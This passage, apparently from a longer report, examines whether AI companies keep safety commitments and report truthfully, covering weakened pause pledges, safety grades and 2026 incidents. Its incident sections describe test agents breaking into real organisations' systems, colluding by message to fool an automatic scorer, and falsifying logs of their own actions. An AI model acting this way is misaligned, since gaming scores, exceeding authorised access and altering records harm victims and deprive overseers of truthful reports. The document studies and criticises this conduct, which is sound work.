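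In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing Meta. According to the filing, Meta found in a 2020 study that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, then stopped the project and did not publish the result. Meta said the study's method was flawed. It may have been, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and could have expected to feel better, but Meta would have run a better study if it had wanted the answer.

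Reuters had also obtained Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after the reporters asked about it. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reviewed and approved the rules.

Such conduct is an uncertain guide to what a company would do about a catastrophe. Harm to teenagers builds up slowly among millions of people who have other troubles too, so a company can doubt the evidence for years with little consequence to itself. If an AI system killed thousands of people, the harm would be impossible to deny, and executives would have far more reason to fear it. But the evidence before a catastrophe will also be incomplete, with flawed studies and uneasy employees. A company that habitually demands proof before it acts will handle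 that evidence badly, because conclusive proof would come only from the catastrophe itself.

### Reasons to think revenue favours caution

Some commercial pressure favors caution. Businesses pay for AI they can rely on, and Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers that each spent at least $1 million in the past year. Most of them pay by usage, so they could leave within weeks if Claude damaged their systems. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to prevent failures that its customers would notice, but much less reason to prevent harm to other people. For example, a bank that uses Claude to write software gains nothing extra from tests of whether Claude could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

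Customers have also been forgiving so far. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Its revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter than in the second, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's and to customer complaints about data retention.

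Accidents could still destroy a great deal of value. Investors put Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so a month's delay that costs $3 billion is worth it to them if it lowers the chance of a company-ending accident by more than 0.2 percentage points. On these figures, selfish shareholders should want a good deal of caution. But if the delay lets a rival take the lead, and that costs Anthropic a tenth of its value, or $150 billion, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 10 percentage points. Competition therefore discourages caution far more than lost sales do.

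A rich company can be patient about AI only as long as it doesn't think AI endangers its main business. Google and Meta ought to be freer of this pressure, because advertising pays for their AI research and would keep paying for it through a slowdown. Their share prices rose in September 2026 when other companies' leaders called for a slowdown. But Google was also rich in 2022, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search engine, and its managers still declared a "code red" and rushed out a chatbot called Bard. Bard made a factual mistake in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were punishing an embarrassing error, and perhaps also the impression that Google was falling behind, so its managers would have learned to check their advertisements and to move faster.

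### Whether safety grades follow the business model

Outside experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's index on a scale where 4.0 is an A. In the summer 2026 index, the two automation companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 2.66 and 2.28, an average of 2.47. The two engagement companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, scored 2.01 and 1.32, an average of 1.67.

A comparison of four companies is weak evidence. Even if the business model made no difference, the two automation companies would take the top two places by chance one time in six. The gap also depends on which companies one counts. Mistral, a French company that sells its models mainly to businesses, came last of the nine in the index with 0.33, and including it lowers the automation average to 1.76. If engagement revenue worsened a company's conduct, the difference should be clearest in the grades for current harms,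 but Google DeepMind and OpenAI both received a C there.

The companies differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of revenue. Anthropic's founders were already worried about catastrophe when they started the company, and they also chose to sell to businesses, so its grade may reflect their views more than who its customers are. Comparing one company before and after it changes its business model would avoid some of this problem. OpenAI introduced advertising between winter 2025 and summer 2026, and its overall grade fell from C+ to C over the same period. But the graders also faulted the leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause, which is unrelated to advertising.

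## Whether companies keep safety promises that cost them something

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and tell the public about the models' limits. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, and Apple did so in July 2024. The White House assigned no one to check whether the companies kept these promises.

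*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, using evidence from the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, but the companies that joined in September 2023 had had more than a year and averaged 45%.

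### What the White House and Seoul commitments show

A company could miss a point in this study without breaking a promise, because only one of the commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish what it did. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 got nothing. Some may have had poor security, but a company with good security also has reason not to describe it to thieves. Their silence can't all be necessary, though, because for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

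A point doesn't show that a company gave anything up, either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them. All 16 got credit for joining a forum to share safety information, because they belonged to the same government consortium. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no images or audio to mark. Some promises were so vague that scoring them was guesswork. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Outsiders can't tell whether signing changed what any company did, so Wang and colleagues want future signatories to publish, perhaps after six months, what they did about each promise.

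The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute, two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026. Both clearly broke their promise to publish one, even though writing the document would have required very little of them.

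Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require similar ones, so having a framework is now weaker evidence of a company's intentions than it was in 2024. What the companies wrote about stopping development is better evidence.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was far more precise than anything the companies told the White House, and keeping it would mean giving up computing power that researchers training new products also wanted.

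Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to the promised fifth. Leike was not a neutral witness, since he had lost an argument over resources and was about to join Anthropic. OpenAI could say that most of the four years remained and that other teams would carry on the work, but it had promised the computing power to the team it disbanded.

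The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded anything secured later. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, 2% of the new total would have been enough to keep the promise.

### How four companies changed their promises to pause

A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training or releasing models once they reach a stated danger threshold. The four companies below each made one between 2023 and early 2025, and all four have since weakened theirs.

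| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | 2026: delay if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | 2023: release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the risk is "high" or lower | 2025: may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
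| Google DeepMind | 2024: put release or development on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards aren't ready in time | 2025: may make its safeguards depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model that poses a "critical" risk it cannot reduce | 2026: a new framework that counts fewer risks and leaves some thresholds undisclosed |

OpenAI reasoned that once a rival had released such a model, the danger would exist whatever OpenAI did. It said it would relax its rules only after confirming that the risk had changed, and that it would announce the decision. Google DeepMind argued that one company's precautions achieve much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. Meta counts a danger only if it is "net-new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way without general-purpose AI. Presumably Meta thinks that holding a model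 back does no good if people can cause the harm anyway.

All these arguments judge a company's risk relative to what others are doing. Each is reasonable for one company, but they work badly when several companies adopt them. Suppose four companies each have a 90% chance of keeping their safeguards. If they decide independently, 3.6 of them keep their safeguards on average. If each drops its safeguards as soon as any other does, all four keep them only 66% of the time, and the rest of the time none do. If a fifth company joins with a 50% chance of keeping its safeguards, all five keep them only 33% of the time. The example leaves out that a company may behave better if it knows its own lapse would release the others from their commitments.

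### Anthropic's promise in detail

Anthropic's original promise was the most explicit. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if it became able to build them before it could follow the matching safety procedures. It wrote in a footnote that the fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written after the British government had endorsed such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

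Anthropic's safety policy has always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how those circumstances widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

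In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up a large team of top researchers. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make that case, Anthropic will delay as needed to make it too.

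Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. That is the most likely situation, because the leading companies are so close to each other, and Anthropic wrote the new policy with it in mind. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to problems with the old policy. Its thresholds were blurry. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and were out of date by the time they finished. Governments had done little. Some safeguards at the higher levels, such as security that could withstand the most capable states, looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made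 little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

Williams and Freund also argue that the change removes an incentive to understate risk. A company's staff have a reason to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would force the company to pause. Removing the required pause should make staff more honest about what they find, but it also gives their findings less effect on what the company does.

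### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic changed its policy before the old version required a pause, so it never violated that requirement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote a personal defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large stake in the company's success.

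Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum where much of this argument took place, said the impression was no accident. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company this way. When he complained that Anthropic was advancing AI capabilities, they offered the policy as the promise he could hold it to. Those conversations were private, but a public exchange supports his account. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had once scolded a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. In 2026, Hubinger replied that he had said only that the conditions for pausing were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

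Habryka's complaint is hard to answer, because a commitment that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is only a forecast of how the company will behave. But he also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz takes much the same view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks the company for admitting the change in advance but still holds that it broke promises people had relied on.

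Anthropic had changed other commitments shortly before they would have mattered. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before training any model that needed the third. It withdrew that promise in March 2025 and put the third level into force in May. Eight days before the third level took effect, Anthropic decided that its security rules need not protect against sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it narrowed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and by November it was telling investors that it might soon cross that threshold. Anthropic published all of these revisions and each had a technical reason, but commitments don't constrain a company much if it can change them when they are about to apply.

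Other parts of the policy did constrain the company. The third level required tighter security and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic built both and has kept them. In 2024 it also reported small failures of its own, including finishing a set of tests three days late. Anthropic has said that it met the third level at a reasonable cost, whereas keeping the promise it withdrew might have meant losing its place among the leading AI developers.

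Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic's best option was to drop the promise openly, rather than pause and fall behind or keep the promise and use the escape clause. Anthropic also began to publish regular risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund name less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules and offer nothing in return.

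### The AI Safety Index

The broadest assessment of the companies' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts gave their lowest grades to plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, with no company getting more than a D+.

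The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They also objected to the clause that now excuses each company from strict rules if its competitors don't follow similar ones, because it could lead all the companies to relax their rules together.

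The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted, and several of the graders share its fears. Another panel might have given higher marks for the same evidence. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, since their customers add their own safety controls.

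The evidence is also limited, consisting mostly of public documents and answers to a survey that only five of the nine companies returned. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that they tell the truth. A secretive company with good practices would therefore score badly, and one that writes well about safety may score higher than it deserves. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked, so small differences in score mean little. The index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

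Anyone can confirm that the companies' pause pledges have become weaker by comparing the old and new documents, without relying on the panel's opinions or trusting the companies. The panel also judged that weakening the pledges was wrong, but Williams and Freund reached a milder conclusion from the same texts.

### Restricted releases

Companies have also taken safety measures that seem to have cost them money. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model called Mythos that could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations instead of releasing the model generally. In June it released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public.

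A company indifferent to safety might well have restricted Mythos too. If criminals had used the model to rob banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and perhaps a ban. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. OpenAI attracted much attention in 2019 by holding back GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs. It released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The danger from Mythos was easier to confirm, because software makers could check the flaws it had found. The restriction is decent evidence that Anthropic is competent, but weaker evidence that it is willing to lose money for safety.

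Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds, and the government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. Because these restrictions were not voluntary, they are not evidence of the companies' own restraint.

### The shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

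Even a purely selfish company had good reasons to hold this model back. Customers would notice its faults. A business that lets an AI system work unsupervised for hours doesn't want one that lies about the results or opens files without permission. OpenAI's models had also attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and a second escape would have been very expensive in court.

The decision still deserves some credit. OpenAI faced an announced competitor and had a product nearly ready. In 2025 it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o although some expert testers felt something was off, but this time it acted on its tests. The decision cost OpenAI little, however, since it could go on selling GPT-6 Astra and released an improved successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A stronger test would involve a model that customers loved and only the safety staff feared.

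### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic lost a contract worth at most $200 million, about 4% of its 2025 revenue, over its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The blacklisting that followed was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away any customer that also sold to the military, and Anthropic couldn't know how many would leave.

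A company that didn't care about the restrictions would probably have given in, because most customers would never hear about the uses they covered. It might still have refused if it expected refusing to please its staff and the public, and Anthropic competes hard for researchers who care about such restrictions. But it would have been risking a lot for an uncertain gain. Of the three episodes, this is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss on principle.

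It is less clear that Anthropic can enforce its principles. During the American campaign against Iran, reports linked Claude to a strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If a company can't find out how a customer used its system, it has to take the customer's word that the use stayed within its limits. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but praised its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

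Discussing this dispute, Mowshowitz says he has more hope that a company will take a particular stand now than that it will take one later because it once said it would, a distinction that also fits the other cases. Anthropic knew what refusing the Pentagon involved and could decide it was worth the consequences, but when it promised in 2023 to pause, it didn't know how strong its competitors would be or how much money would be at stake.

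In all three episodes the companies limited who could use a model, or for what. None of them stopped training more capable models. The old pause commitments were meant to bring about such a stop, which would be the biggest sacrifice for a frontier company. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead in nearly every case, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

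## Whether companies tell the truth about their own systems

A frontier AI company decides which dangers to look for in its models, runs most of the tests itself and chooses which results to publish. Outsiders seldom learn which tests it dropped or repeated. At a September briefing covered in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside the companies often haven't gone through much safety testing and run without safeguards. The tests that companies publish before a release may therefore not reflect how they use the models themselves. Chan is not hostile to the industry; he co-wrote his latest paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

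A company can mislead readers by lying, by leaving things out, or by being wrong. Lies are probably the rarest, since any employee who knows the truth could expose them. Leaving things out is safer for the company because every sentence it publishes can still be true. Suppose a model is dangerous and a company runs five independent tests for the danger, each with a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that all five miss it is only about 1 in 400, but the chance that at least one does is 83%. A company that publishes only the result it prefers can therefore usually report, truthfully, that the model passed a test.

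A company can be wrong about its own systems without lying. In 2026 two companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, in some cases months earlier, and that none of their staff had noticed.

### Models that broke into real systems

All the incidents in the table happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets but attacked real ones.

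| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the company disclosed it | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Mainly 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI later traced it to its own models | 21 July | METR and Redwood Research, published 26 August |
| Anthropic: first three | From April | Anthropic, reviewing old tests | 30 July | METR, under an agreement announced in September |
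| Anthropic: fourth | January | Anthropic, collecting records for METR | 9 September | The same METR investigation |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. On 20 July OpenAI's staff realised that its own models were responsible and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July they told the public. OpenAI agrees with the California attorney general's complaint that it heard of the attack from Hugging Face, but says its own alarm revealed who was behind it.

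OpenAI acted promptly once it knew of the problem, but it could have found out much sooner. In late May, an internal team saw AI agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which they should have been able to do. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that the staff on call traced the alert to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing two days later. The leaders handling that response did not know about the agents' messages.

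OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and they differ slightly on blame. In the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that summarises the report, says they "should have" done so.

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was one OpenAI had built for internal research, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted. Companies mostly publish safety reports on models they release, so the public might never have heard of this one if it had stayed inside OpenAI's network.

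### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the models had behaved. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 that joined the attack. In its own post, OpenAI called the search for answers to the test a primary driver of the incident. The researchers found instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

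The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in falsifying parts of about 7% of the records examined. The successful cases were small trials, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. But a company uses these records to find out what its models have done, so if models learn to alter them convincingly, even an honest company will unknowingly publish false accounts of what they did.

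The people checking the records already depend on AI to read them. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the dates and the questions, and it could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR, which took no payment but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models, stated that, apart from the removals identified in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators' remit didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation. The story of the missed warnings in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, which is easier to believe than most corporate statements because it makes the company look careless. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the exact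 instructions its researchers had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how much of the behaviour OpenAI had caused.

### Anthropic's second explanation

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, searched 141,006 test runs and had found three break-ins by the next day. It tried to notify the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

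The search missed a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, so the outside investigation was useful even before the investigators began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. In a separate case, the British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

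In July Anthropic described the first three break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet, and Claude appeared to believe what it had been told, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Claude had seen plenty of evidence that the targets were real and had explained it away. When researchers reran the newest model from various points in its attack, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

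This looks like an honest mistake, and Anthropic corrected it within six weeks. But the mistake had suited the company, which used its July post to explain how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. When people want to think well of their product, most of their honest mistakes will flatter it. One case is weak evidence of bias, but a reader could test for it by listing a company's corrections over several years and counting how many made its models look worse.

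Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI had given it. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

### Who has to report an incident

The public knows the details of only a few of these episodes. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

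OpenAI's arrangements are voluntary. After the Hugging Face attack, it said it was strengthening its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or allow it to restart. Automated monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under such a rule, the alert of 27 June might well have ended differently. But these rules cover telling people inside OpenAI, and the company still decides what to tell everyone else, though it promises to keep sharing what it learns.

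Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. That would make omissions easier to spot, because outsiders could compare the reports with the criteria.

California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company and hurts nobody may therefore not count, even though this is the kind of early warning a regulator would most want.

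### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees can reveal some of what companies don't disclose, if they are free to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

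Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such terms. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he lied. But it would also be troubling if he hadn't known, because the agreements determined what the public could learn from people who had seen OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

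Some limits applied to people who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say over what was appropriate. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such AI, left in October 2024 and also complained of tightening limits on what he could publish. Another reason he gave Fortune (2024) for leaving was that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype.

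### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had led its work on transparency, so he knew how the company described its risks to the public. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and now rushes from one launch to the next without enough care. He thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

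OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, and that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. It disputed little of what Robinson wrote. According to Constantin, Robinson accuses OpenAI of carelessness, not of publishing false reports. Coming from the person in charge of transparency, that is mildly reassuring about the company's honesty but worrying about its competence.

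### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days before Constantin's article appeared, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

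The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied misconduct in an open letter on 8 October. They wrote that OpenAI's comments about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI answered that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

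Outsiders can't settle whether companies tell the truth about their own systems, because the evidence is confidential. OpenAI has good reasons to guard some secrets, since details of how a model escaped its test environment could help another model escape or help a criminal. But Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three fired employees had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI lost people who knew about its most embarrassing failure.

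The effect on remaining staff depends on how clear the rules were. Colleagues who follow the rules have nothing new to fear if the three broke one that everyone understood, but if the three were doing what staff had always done, nobody can tell which conversations with outsiders could get them fired, and the sensible response is to have none. OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers for alleged leaks in 2024, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that his alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts.

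OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators is consistent with the dismissals, because a company can approve one channel for sharing information and punish employees for using others. OpenAI would still decide which outsiders learn what.

### Whistleblower protection

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company in its index to have published its full policy on how staff can raise concerns, and noted that it did so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its safety policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These policies help, but the companies set them and can change them.

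Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. A researcher who thinks a model could kill thousands of people may have neither to report, because few laws forbid building such a model. California's 2025 law fills part of this gap by forbidding frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

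The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who comes across a problem may have to rely on older laws. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, but not to journalists or independent safety organisations. It would therefore probably not have helped OpenAI's three researchers, even if they had shared the information to warn people.

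American law forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders. At a publicly traded AI company, an employee who speaks up because they think investors have been misled about catastrophic risk therefore has clearer legal protection than one who only thinks the risk is too high. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers who report dangers as well as crimes.

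### How funding affects published results

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a seller studies its own product. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, a nonprofit that assesses medical evidence. Drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

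The sponsored studies were at least as rigorous by the usual measures, and slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the bias came from things those measures don't cover, which could include testing a drug against a weak alternative or leaving bad results unpublished.

Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) checked whether 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the US drug regulator were published in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when only 51% had.

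AI has no comparable count, because no regulator keeps a record of every safety test a company has run. Shivalika Singh and colleagues came closest in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a popular website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. They found that a few large companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor, and the website's operators disputed some of their findings. The scores measured how much people liked the answers, and nobody has shown that companies also publish only their best results on safety tests.

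In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and published less on what happens once people use the products. Companies may be specialising because they have unusual access to unreleased models. But they also have the best data on how people use their products, and the most to lose from publishing it.

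The drug studies justify discounting company research, but not ignoring it. A ratio of 1.27 indicates a moderate bias, and most of the sponsored drugs that looked effective probably were. The bias could be larger in AI because a company can rerun a test in an afternoon and doesn't have to register it beforehand.

### Damaging findings that companies published themselves

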